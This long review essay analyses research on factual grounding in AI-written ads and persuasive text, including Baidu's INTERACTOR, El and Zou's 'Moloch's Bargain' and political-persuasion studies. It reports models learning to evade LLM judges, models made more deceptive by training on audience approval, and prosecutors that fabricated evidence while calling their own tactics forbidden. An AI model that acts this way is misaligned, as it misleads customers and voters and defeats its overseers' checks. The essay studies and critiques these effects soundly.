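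The video judge comes closer to measuring grounding. It compares each claim in a script with the product's listing and quotes any words the listing doesn't support. In one case, the system used such a finding to change "a full year of battery life" to the listing's "up to 12 months". But the judge had passed the script in 60 of the 88 reviews in which people marked a problem. Some of those problems were awkward phrasing, so this isn't the judge's miss rate for unsupported claims, but it suggests that a separate factual check still needs human review.

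Amazon's researchers may have found the same gap. They also built AutoEval-Update, which revises the judge's prompt as standards change. It selects a sample of texts for human review, then a stronger language model examines disagreements between the judge and the reviewers and proposes a new prompt. In a published example, the new prompt includes a separate accuracy score for whether the text avoids "overclaims or exaggerations", and tells the judge to reject any text that scores below 4 out of 5.

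The researchers report only overall results, so we don't know how well that score finds overclaims. Accuracy on the test texts was 68.4% with the original prompt and between 66.9% and 72.7% with the revised prompts, depending on how the system had chosen the sample. The published error rates all match fractions of 174, so the test set probably had only 174 texts. If so, the best revision made six fewer mistakes than the original, which could easily be luck. When the stronger model also chose the thresholds, accuracy fell to 51.7%, and the researchers concluded that people should keep setting them.

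### More clicks, but not a higher click rate

MarketingFM's texts also ran as real advertisements against the shop's generic templates, such as "Come Find Your Favorite" followed by the keyword. In the second test, they got 8% more clicks on mobile and 9% more on desktop. The researchers summarize this as "up to 9% higher click-through rates", but the click-through rate, which is the share of displayed advertisements that people click, rose by only 0.04 percentage points on mobile and 0.24 on desktop. Neither change was statistically significant. The search engine had shown the new advertisements 8% more often on mobile and 12% more often on desktop.

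In the first test, with the retriever that confused cups and hockey, the click-through rate rose by 1.21 percentage points on mobile, an increase that also narrowly missed statistical significance. The two tests used different keywords and prompts, so this doesn't mean that the worse retriever worked better. The generated ads were compared with templates, not with ads that a language model wrote without retrieval, so the extra clicks could come from retrieval, more specific wording or the calls to action.

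## Baidu's search advertisements: training a model to match the advertiser's page

Amazon's headlines were often too general to be wrong, but a longer advertisement needs specific details, which usually come from the advertiser's landing page. Microsoft and Baidu both built systems that write advertisements from this page, but their models added offers that weren't on it. Microsoft removed these offers with rules, while Baidu trained its model to avoid them.

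Golobokov, Chai and colleagues (2022), in *DeepGen*, describe Microsoft's system, which wrote about 4% of the advertisements on the Bing search engine. Its models had learned from advertisements by the businesses themselves, and sometimes produced popular claims such as "Free Shipping" or "15% Discount" for pages that offered neither. The researchers compiled lists of risky phrases and brand names to check, and compared web addresses in the text with the landing page's own. These rules removed about 15% of one model's texts. Trained reviewers then judged whether the landing page supported what was left:

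| Source of the advertisement | Supported by the landing page |
|---|---|
| The advertisers themselves | 92.7% |
| Model without rules | 91.1% |
| Model with rules applied to its training data | 95.6% |
| Model with rules applied to its output | 95.6% |
| Model with both | 97.0% |

The advertisers' own texts failed to match their pages almost as often as the model's did, so the model probably learned this from them. A shop may know about an offer that isn't on its page, but a model that imitates the shop's advertisements has no access to that information.

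The output filter also removed more supported texts than unsupported ones. Out of every 100 texts, about nine were unsupported before filtering. The filter passed 85, of which about four were unsupported, so it removed roughly five unsupported texts and ten supported ones.

### Drafting, criticism and revision

*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the descriptions shown with advertisement titles on Baidu, a leading Chinese search engine. Baidu has used the system since late May 2026, and it serves more than 140,000 advertisers. A good description should give background knowledge that answers the user's search and present the advertiser's selling points.

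The model receives the search query and information from the landing page, and has up to three turns. A typical run goes as follows:

1. The model sends the query to an in-house search engine, which returns one web page of background knowledge.
2. It writes a description. Two judges, both language models, return a pass or fail with a written explanation. One looks for background knowledge and the other checks consistency with the landing page.
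3. If the description fails, the model revises it in response to the explanations.

The consistency judge lists every function, offer, price and brand in the description and looks for each one on the landing page. If any item is missing, the whole description fails, even if that item seems reasonable.

In a published example, someone searched for recommended electric pianos. The seller's landing page listed Yamaha and Medeli pianos, a warranty and door-to-door delivery. The first draft promised free shipping and a limited-time discount, and left out the buying advice the search had found. The judges flagged the free shipping and the missing advice. The revised description opened with advice for beginners and replaced free shipping with door-to-door delivery. It kept the limited-time discount, although the landing page, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention one.

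The advertisement may also have changed the retrieved advice. The published extract from the search result lists reputation, feel and sound quality as things beginners should consider. The advertisement lists keyboard quality, feel and reputation, and then praises the piano's keyboard. The full search result may mention keyboards, but the knowledge judge mainly checks whether the description contains retrieved knowledge, not whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

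### Rewarding consistency and clicks together

The same judges supply part of the reward during training. For each final description, the reward is

r = w₁K + w₂L + w₃C,

where K is 1 if the description passes the knowledge check and 0 otherwise, L is the same for consistency with the landing page, and C is the probability that a user will click, as predicted by a separate model. The weights are 1, 2 and 5, presumably in that order.

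Passing the consistency check is then worth 2 points, as much as a rise of 40 percentage points in the predicted click rate. That rate averaged about 12% in the tests, so an invented offer will almost never raise the total score if the judge detects it. An undetected offer, however, loses no points and may attract clicks.

The model writes eight versions of each advertisement, and training favours those that score better than the others. When all eight pass both checks, only the predicted click rate determines which versions are favoured. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to attract clicks even after it has learned to pass the checks.

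An earlier Baidu system shows why the reward needs to measure more than sales. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an advertising model with different rewards. Adding a reward for predicted conversions (clicks that lead to a purchase or another result the advertiser wants) raised the predicted conversion rate from 0.128% to 0.450%, but lowered a combined score for correctness, relevance and compliance from 0.881 to 0.658. The researchers next added a reward for variety, and then one for the combined score itself. This last reward raised the score from 0.621 to 0.935 and lowered the predicted conversion rate from 0.320% to 0.184%. The score was bound to rise once the model was rewarded for it, so the fall in conversions is more informative. It suggests that some of the earlier predicted conversions depended on text that was wrong, irrelevant or against the rules.

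### Why written criticism mattered

Wei and colleagues compared INTERACTOR with Baidu's previous production system and with two earlier methods designed for titles, which they rebuilt on the same base model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the first method, CTOP, which learned from click results on a shopping platform and uses retrieval only to find well-written advertisements whose style it can imitate. *Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, DIVER, which was built to write varied headlines for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Baidu's previous system had the same knowledge search and reward design as INTERACTOR but wrote each description in a single pass.

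The test used 10,000 pairs of queries and advertisements, all more recent than the training data. Faithfulness is the share of descriptions that passed the consistency check, and informativeness is the share that passed the knowledge check.

| System | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTOP | 0.274 | 0.634 | 7.8% |
| DIVER | 0.359 | 0.724 | 11.0% |
| Single-pass system | 0.693 | 0.726 | 12.3% |
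| INTERACTOR without written criticism | 0.636 | 0.706 | 12.3% |
| INTERACTOR, next-to-last turn | 0.694 | 0.798 | 12.5% |
| INTERACTOR, final description | 0.715 | 0.872 | 12.4% |

The share of descriptions with at least one unsupported claim was 27.4% for the single-pass system and 12.8% for INTERACTOR. The revised piano description makes about eight claims about the product. If every description made eight and errors were independent, the share of claims that were unsupported would have fallen from about 3.9% to 1.7%.

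The version without written criticism still had several turns, but the judges returned only a pass or fail verdict. It did slightly worse than the single-pass system. A failing verdict that doesn't identify the faulty phrase apparently does little to help the model correct a description.

About half of the improvement was already present at the next-to-last turn, so training had also taught the model to write better drafts. The last revision raised faithfulness by 7.4 percentage points and lowered the predicted click rate by only 0.1 points. This is an encouraging sign that accurate advertisements can still sell, although a model predicted those clicks.

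Criticism also helped a model that had no special training, much as repair did in the restaurant descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.589 when it critiqued and revised its own drafts, and 0.683 with Baidu's knowledge search and judges. The researchers added the search and the judges together, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

A narrower writing task may need no such training. In *Design Your Ad*, a study at the online shop JD.com, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) instructed models to write using only words from the seller's list of selling points. Human reviewers accepted 97.0% to 99.6% of the texts as both factual and readable. The highest rate was for Qwen3, a general-purpose model that the researchers hadn't trained for the task. The texts were mostly strings of product features, so the approach would be less suitable for a description that also has to answer a question.

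### DIVER and the single-pass system

At first sight, the results for DIVER and the single-pass system suggest that retrieval makes descriptions more informative but not more faithful. Informativeness nearly doubled, from 0.359 to 0.693, while faithfulness rose only from 0.724 to 0.726.

But the two systems differ in their rewards as well as in retrieval. DIVER's original reward covers faithfulness, predicted clicks, variety, the number of headlines and their format. The single-pass system's reward covers background knowledge, consistency with the landing page and predicted clicks. The higher informativeness could therefore come from retrieving knowledge, rewarding its use, or both.

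The informativeness measure also favours retrieval, because a description usually passes only if it contains knowledge from the retrieved page, which DIVER was not given.

The nearly equal faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret. Both systems had the landing page, which contains the facts about the product. The additional search supplied only background on the query, and an encyclopaedia article about pianos, for example, would probably not stop a model from inventing a free shipping offer. Retrieval might even have lowered the faithfulness score, because the consistency judge may use only the landing page. It could then mark a true statement about an ingredient's effects as inconsistent if the statement came from the retrieved article. A stronger reward for consistency could have offset this drop.

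Running the single-pass system without the knowledge search, but with the same reward, would show what the search contributes. Measuring what the landing page contributes would require a version without it, and every system in the comparison had the page.

DIVER's own tests show that a faithfulness reward can also achieve very little. Removing the reward lowered the score given by a separate entailment classifier only from 76.7 to 75.1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 83.8 without any training for the task. DIVER's reward was a number from a classifier, so it couldn't show which phrase was wrong.

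### The same rubric in training and testing

According to the appendix to the INTERACTOR paper, Qwen3-30B-A3B judged faithfulness during training and was also the base model for the writer. For the final scores, the researchers used a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, with the same prompts.

Changing the judge model protects against the quirks of one judge, but not against faults in the rubric. INTERACTOR also had an advantage at test time, because it could revise its descriptions after a judge had applied the same rubric to them, before the final evaluation.

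The researchers checked the training judge against people, who agreed with it on more than 80% of 200 samples. They report no such check for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Training can also make a judge less accurate by teaching the writer which additions the judge misses. Suppose that 30% of descriptions are faulty and the judge catches 90% of them with no false alarms. It would then flag 27% of descriptions, about the same as for the single-pass system. If the writer learned only to evade the judge, 30% would still be faulty, and the flagged share would fall to 12.8% when the detection rate had dropped to 43%. Such a large drop seems unlikely, because the criticism does remove specific unsupported phrases. Still, evasion could account for part of the gain, and the limited-time discount is the kind of phrase the judge might miss. Wei and colleagues could test this by having people check descriptions from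 both systems against the landing pages.

### Customer-service answers judged by experts

Another advertising system gives better evidence that this kind of training works, because people judged the results. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the team built at Tencent to answer advertisers' questions, such as where to find an account ID. They were particularly concerned about invented web links.

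The researchers first trained the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning with a four-part reward. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored its style and safety. For the fourth part, software checked the links. It accepted a link that either appeared in the retrieved documents or both began with an approved address and opened.

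Experts then counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any fabricated or unsupported content. The test set had 3,000 questions. Graph retrieval combines ordinary search with a search that follows the connections between products, rules and procedures.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Ordinary retrieval | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17% (35 answers) | 0.60% (18) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.17% (35) | 0.47% (14) |
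| After reinforcement learning | 0.17% (5) | 0.13% (4) |

With ordinary retrieval, supervised fine-tuning did not change the rate, but after reinforcement learning it was 86% lower than before training. The paper's headline figure, a 72% reduction, is for graph retrieval, where the count fell from 14 answers to 4. Graph retrieval helped the untrained model considerably, but after reinforcement learning it was better than ordinary retrieval by only one answer in 3,000.

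When the model used ordinary retrieval, experts rated the completeness of its answers at 6.20 out of 10 before training and 6.46 after reinforcement learning. Its improvement therefore didn't come just from saying less, unlike that of the model Pham and colleagues trained.

Customer service is an easier setting than advertising because the model doesn't have to make plain facts sound exciting. Every version used retrieval, so the results show the effect of training but not of retrieval itself. On a separate test of questions that the supplied text couldn't answer, the model's accuracy rose from 44.6% to only 53.4%. An advertising model with the same weakness would still invent many details that the landing page doesn't give.

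### A small increase in revenue

Baidu tested INTERACTOR on live search traffic, displaying more than 60 million advertisements. Advertising revenue rose by 0.74% (95% confidence interval 0.13% to 1.40%).

INTERACTOR was compared with Baidu's previous production setup, which already used retrieval. INTERACTOR supplied two candidate descriptions for each advertisement, and ranking software chose among thousands of possible combinations of titles, descriptions and images. The revenue figure therefore reflects the effect of having better candidates available, and can't show how much of the gain came from greater faithfulness.

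Human reviewers also graded 400 descriptions from each group. The share in the top grade was 7 percentage points higher with INTERACTOR, with a margin of error of up to about 7 points. In the routine review for June, after the full launch, the share was 9 points higher than in the first three weeks of May. The top grade concerns the overall quality of the content, and Baidu hasn't published its criteria. A description could presumably earn a better grade by answering the user's question well, even if its product claims were no more accurate.

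### Black sesame and white hair

Wei and colleagues illustrate the purpose of ad descriptions with the query "Can black sesame turn white hair black?" Suppose a seller claims on its landing page that its black sesame powder does this. A description that repeats the claim passes the consistency check because the page supports it. The judge must ignore the underlying model's outside knowledge, so it has to pass the description even if that knowledge gives good reason to doubt the claim.

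The landing page is the advertiser's own account, just as Save the Children's website in the PersuaBot study was the charity's. The faithfulness score of 0.872 does not distinguish between a claim about the powder's effect on hair and one about its price.

The background search could help by finding an article that disputes the promise. But the knowledge judge requires retrieved knowledge to be consistent with the services on the landing page, probably to keep out irrelevant facts. Taken literally, this rule could also fail a description that mentioned the article's doubts, which would train the model to leave them out.

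Protection against false health claims therefore depends on a separate filter with more than 100 rules and several models. The filter checks advertisements written by people and by language models, and prohibits claims about treatment, diagnosis or medication without sufficient evidence. Each day, it deletes 4.3% of the generated descriptions in the health category and 2.7% in financial services. On the test set, the consistency judge failed 14.1% of health descriptions and 7.7% of financial services descriptions. If these figures are comparable, at least two thirds of the health descriptions that fail the consistency check would get through the filter.

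Wei and colleagues also report that the filter removed all of the more than 10,000 descriptions that people had labelled unsuitable, including some that exaggerated what the landing page offered. This result and the deletion rates could both be accurate if people label fewer descriptions unsuitable than the judge marks as inconsistent, or if Baidu developed the filter using the same examples. A harder test would use advertisements that match their landing pages but make health claims that medical evidence contradicts.

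## Training for sales and votes: when competition increases deception

Baidu rewarded its advertising model for matching the landing page as well as for attracting clicks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested training on audience preference alone. They gave language models source material, told them to write persuasively but truthfully, and trained them on the texts that a simulated audience liked best. In most tests, the trained models won over more of the audience but also wrote more text that a detector flagged as deceptive.

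According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the title goes back to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The essay uses the name of the ancient god Moloch for competition that pushes everyone towards something nobody wants.

Every model had the source material before and after training, so the comparison shows what training changed but not how many errors the source material prevented.

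### How a pitch wins

| Setting | Source material | Text to write | Instruction about truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Amazon descriptions of electronics | A one-paragraph sales pitch | Stay true to the description |
| Elections | Biographies of congressional candidates | A short campaign speech | Stay faithful to the biography |
| Social media | CNN and Daily Mail articles | A post that gets the most likes | Stay faithful to the facts |

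Each setting had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. The writers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the sales setting, training worked like this:

1. The model writes two pitches for the same product, with some written reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 customers. Each one reads both pitches, comments on them and chooses which product to buy.
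3. The pitch with more votes becomes a training example, together with the reasoning that led to it. The losing pitch is thrown away.

The customers were mostly film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. If a is the source and m the winning text, it minimises

loss = −log π(m | a),

where π(m | a) is the probability that the model gives to the winning text. A second method, text feedback, adds a similar term for the customers' comments, so that the model also learns to predict what they liked and disliked.

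Neither formula has a term for whether the source supports the text. The customers couldn't check this themselves, because they saw the two pitches but not the product description.

### The silicone watch case

One of the products was a case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch. El and Zou published fragments of three pitches for it and reported that the product description doesn't mention silicone:

| Version | Wording | Compared with the description |
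|---|---|---|
| Before training | "Protect your Garmin Fenix 5X" | No claim about the material |
| After rejection fine-tuning | "Made from high-quality materials" | Puffery |
| After text feedback | "soft and flexible **silicone material**" | **Not in the description** |

El and Zou call the silicone a fabricated detail, but it might be true, since many soft watch cases are made of silicone. Like the desk lamp's free delivery, it is an addition that the record alone can't confirm or rule out.

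Some of the descriptions said very little about the product. The example El and Zou print, for a refurbished Samsung watch, explains only how Amazon's refurbishment programme works. The watch's features appear only in the product title. A model that has to write a persuasive paragraph from this has a strong incentive to add details about Samsung watches, whether recalled from its training data or guessed.

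### The headline figures and the rates behind them

The abstract reports three bargains:

- In sales, 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

The gains and the harms are measured on different scales. The "6.3% more sales" figure means that customers chose the trained model over the untrained one 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The 14.0% figure is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

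In the table below, each cell for a trained model gives the share of its texts flagged as deceptive, followed by the share of choices it won against the untrained model.

| Setting | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43%, won 50.1% | 1.27%, won 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41%, won 56.3% | 2.60%, won 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97%, won 52.4% | 7.23%, won 53.0% |
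| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41%, won 54.2% | 6.41%, won 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97%, won 55.4% | 4.79%, won 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64%, won 52.8% | 5.53%, won 52.4% |

Two of the three headline pairs combine results from different models or methods. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation is Qwen's. The abstract on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, still has these pairs, although the matching figures would have made much the same point. (Llama's 4.9% gain in votes came with 26.2% more disinformation.)

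Disinformation fell in one setting. Llama's social media posts became more popular after training, but the share containing disinformation dropped from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback. Qwen's sales pitches were a different kind of exception, because they sold hardly any better after training while the flagged share rose by 40 to 57%.

### Three more pitches in a thousand

A commenter on the Language Log post complained of "spurious precision" in the 188.6% figure. The complaint is fair, because many of these percentages are based on only a few texts.

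Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. These figures are averages of three runs of El and Zou's detector on each set of pitches. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. The count for the untrained model therefore varied by as much as 8 between runs on the same text, which is more than the average difference of about 3 between the models.

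A second experiment suggests how noisy these rates are. El and Zou repeated the training with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's disinformation rate after text feedback was 4.79% with both audiences. But the untrained model's rate was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, so the relative increase shrank from 188.6% to 77.4%. The untrained model hadn't learned from either audience, so its rate probably changed because it wrote new posts. Llama's untrained rate also fell, from 7.78% to 5.86%, a drop almost as large as the one that followed its training.

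With the second audience, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and disinformation on social media by 9.2%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Four of the twelve comparisons across these three measures showed a decrease.

The rise in Qwen's social media posts still looks real, since even the smaller figure is an increase from about 28 posts to 49. Misrepresentation in sales also rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. These comparisons share baselines, so they aren't independent, but a small real increase seems more likely than not. The evidence for elections is weaker.

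El and Zou also report a strong correlation between performance and misalignment in eight of ten cases. But each case seems to have only three points, the untrained model and its two trained versions, and three points often correlate strongly by chance.

### What the detector was asked

GPT-4o did the detection, using both the source and the finished text. For sales, it checked whether the text recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce, a criterion El and Zou based on U.S. consumer protection law. Taken literally, this criterion covers conduct that the pitch recommends, not what the pitch says about the product, and it doesn't test whether the description supports each claim.

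This may explain why the rates are so low. In Vectara's benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B put unsupported content in 51.3% of restaurant descriptions. Here, the detector flagged only 2.28% of the same model's sales pitches. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the detector missed unsupported claims in many pitches.

For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that wasn't explicitly in the source. This is closer to a test of grounding, but it misses an invented endorsement and flags a correct figure that the model remembered from training. The result also depends on how many figures a text contains. Before training, a post about a bombing in Quetta gave no casualty numbers. After rejection fine-tuning, it correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured, and after text feedback, it gave the death toll as 80. If training taught the model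 to use more figures, disinformation could rise even if the model got each figure right as often as before.

El and Zou checked the detector by hand on 20 texts for each question. For sales, it flagged eight of the ten pitches they judged deceptive and none of the ten they judged acceptable. Its flags are fairly trustworthy, but it misses some deception. If it caught 80% of all deceptive pitches and raised no false alarms, the true rate for Llama before training would be about 2.9% instead of the measured 2.28%. The true rate would be about 4.6% if it caught only half, which is possible because ten examples are too few to rule it out.

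### Why the instruction to stay truthful didn't hold

The writing task included an instruction to stay true to the description. If a pitch with an unsupported claim won the vote, it became a training example of how to respond to that instruction. Training could therefore make the model less likely to follow the instruction, even though it remained in the task.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let p be the share of drafts with a deceptive claim, and w the share of votes that the deceptive draft wins when only one of the two has such a claim. The share of deceptive texts among the winners is then

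p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

If the audience is indifferent (w = 50%), this equals p and nothing changes. If the deceptive draft always wins, it is just under 2p. For Qwen's sales pitches, p was 0.91%, so only about 18 of the 1,024 training products would have had one deceptive draft and one clean one. The rate rose to 1.43%, which is what we would expect if the deceptive draft won about 79% of those contests and the trained model copied the mix of its examples.

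By the same reasoning, the rate on social media could rise from 1.66% to at most 3.3%, but rejection fine-tuning raised it to 3.97%. Either the model learned a broader pattern from the winning posts, such as using precise figures, or the 1.66% was unusually low to begin with, as the second experiment suggests. A control model trained on randomly chosen drafts would separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of training itself.

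In Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey trials, the prosecutor fabricated more as it learned to sway the juror, even though its prompt told it to be honest. Another version of the prompt also listed eleven forbidden tactics, including fabrication. Before training, the list reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. During training, the models soon went back to using them, even though they identified the tactics as forbidden in their written reasoning.

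### Customers who believe the pitch

Simulated customers may reward deception more than real ones would. The AI newsletter *The Batch*, in its article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, called the small set of simulated personas a significant limitation. El and Zou also note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones at the same points in sales conversations. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of simulated customers kept considering the offer, compared with 45.3% of real ones. When the seller pushed to close the deal, 10.7% of simulated customers and 18.9% of real ones resisted. A model trained on such simulated customers would learn to use pressure that drives real buyers away.

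The simulated Old Bailey juror was even more trusting, because its prompt stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. After training, one prosecutor supported a charge of stealing a sailor's bag with "a public-house surveillance video", which a real juror would have dismissed because the trials in the collection end in 1913.

El and Zou also tested their sales pitches on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair from before training and one from after. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). El and Zou treat the choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. Still, the improvement in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people. The test doesn't show whether people preferred the deceptive pitches in particular,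 and participants couldn't check the claims against the product descriptions. Political conversations with real people, in which accuracy also fell, are better evidence on that question.

It is also unclear whether larger models show the same pattern. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini with rejection fine-tuning, after which it won 58.1% of sales contests, but they give no deception rates for it. OpenAI's software blocked training on the election task. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

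### Later experiments and a penalty for fabrication

No one seems to have repeated El and Zou's experiment exactly, but several studies have tested the same idea. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for its own gain. It became more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and the training method kept the model close to its original behaviour. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 training steps with a reward for business results raised the rate of deception by 2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. The training may have been too short to show an effect, as Wei and colleagues used 100 steps.

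The study by Wei and colleagues is the most relevant to grounding, because its auditor checked for people, objects, documents, dates and numbers that weren't in the evidence. The study also tested the trained prosecutors on a task outside their training, persuading a buyer to view a house. As sellers, the models had up to five facts, such as whether the house had a garage. Both models invented substantially more claims about the houses than they had before training, and the larger model's count more than doubled.

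Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts. But none of those transcripts came from the models trained purely to persuade, so the check doesn't cover the texts with the most fabrication.

Wei and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, it became

reward = increase in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used.

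After 200 steps, the models used about 55% fewer forbidden tactics but gained less persuasiveness. The shift in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one when they trained without penalties or a list of tactics. Fine-tuning first on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini led to 72% and 61% fewer forbidden tactics and larger gains in persuasiveness.

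Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe. Fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove. One reason may be that the penalty counts each tactic once, so a prosecutor who invents six pieces of evidence loses the same 0.3 as one who invents one. Baidu's consistency check has the same weakness, since adding a second unsupported offer to a description brings no further penalty. Penalizing each unsupported claim would discourage additional ones, although a model could then avoid the penalty by making fewer claims.

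Extra training taught the models to identify invented evidence almost perfectly, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Models also need an incentive to leave out claims they can identify as unsupported.

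## Political persuasion: more claims, less accuracy

El and Zou used mostly simulated audiences. Experiments on political conversations have tested larger models on tens of thousands of real people. The most persuasive models make more claims of every kind, and under some prompts a larger share of those claims is false. This may explain why persuasive text contains false claims.

### 466,769 claims about British politics

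*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its prompt, any extra training in persuasion, and whether it received information about the participant.

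They measured accuracy in two steps:

1. GPT-4o extracted the checkable claims from each of the models' messages. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or 0.70 per message.
2. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Claims above 50 counted as accurate.

Two professional fact-checkers repeated this work on 198 messages. Their results correlated with the software's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. These correlations support comparisons between conditions more than they support the absolute rates, because software that scored every message ten points too low would have the same correlation. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o.

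Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

### The most persuasive prompt asked for facts

Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others described a technique such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most successful prompt, an instruction to present facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group, while the basic prompt shifted them by 8.3.

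Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the information prompt caused the extra persuasion. It is less certain that the number of claims was the reason, because a prompt that asks for evidence also changes the argument's tone and structure.

For the two most persuasive models, the same prompt lowered accuracy considerably:

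| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so small differences between experiments are weak evidence. The gap between prompts within each experiment is more reliable.

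The wording of the prompt may explain the lower accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reprints the full prompt, which instructs the model to cite specific studies and to "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". Facts that few people know are often rare in the training data too, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to get such rare facts wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by asking for familiar facts instead.

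Differences between models followed a similar pattern. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In another test, open models wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

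Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations instead raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, without making them significantly more persuasive. GPT-4o probably wrote many of those conversations, so the open models may have learned from a more accurate model. El and Zou's models learned from their own winning texts rather than from a more accurate model's.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

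Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. One large Llama model told to use fabricated information was also no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary information prompt.

This second test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But if false claims persuade no better than true ones, a campaign could replace them with true ones with little loss of persuasiveness. Fabrication was associated with success in the Old Bailey trials, but the simulated juror was told to believe all the evidence.

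### Five claims and fifteen

A conversation can contain more false claims even when accuracy stays the same. If it makes n claims and a share a of them is accurate, then

expected false claims = n × (1 − a).

At 90% accuracy, a text with 5 claims contains 0.5 false ones on average, and a text with 15 contains 1.5. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim rises from 41% to 79%. To keep the average at 0.5 with 15 claims, accuracy would have to rise to 96.7%.

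In the 2025 experiments, the researchers selected the 500 conversations in which they expected the combination of model, prompt and training to be most persuasive. These contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the selected group and 0.9 across the study. At the lower error rate, 22.1 claims would have included about 3.5 inaccurate ones, so a little under half of the increase came from the larger number of claims and the rest from the higher error rate.

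The listener also heard roughly 16 accurate claims instead of 5. Someone who remembered every claim would have learned more true things and more false ones, and a claim-level rate doesn't show whether that is better overall. It is probably worse for a seller or campaign that is liable for each false statement.

### Limiting a model to human speed

If the number of claims matters this much, a model that writes less should be less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested this against 43 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could practise against the AI that had beaten them in an earlier experiment.

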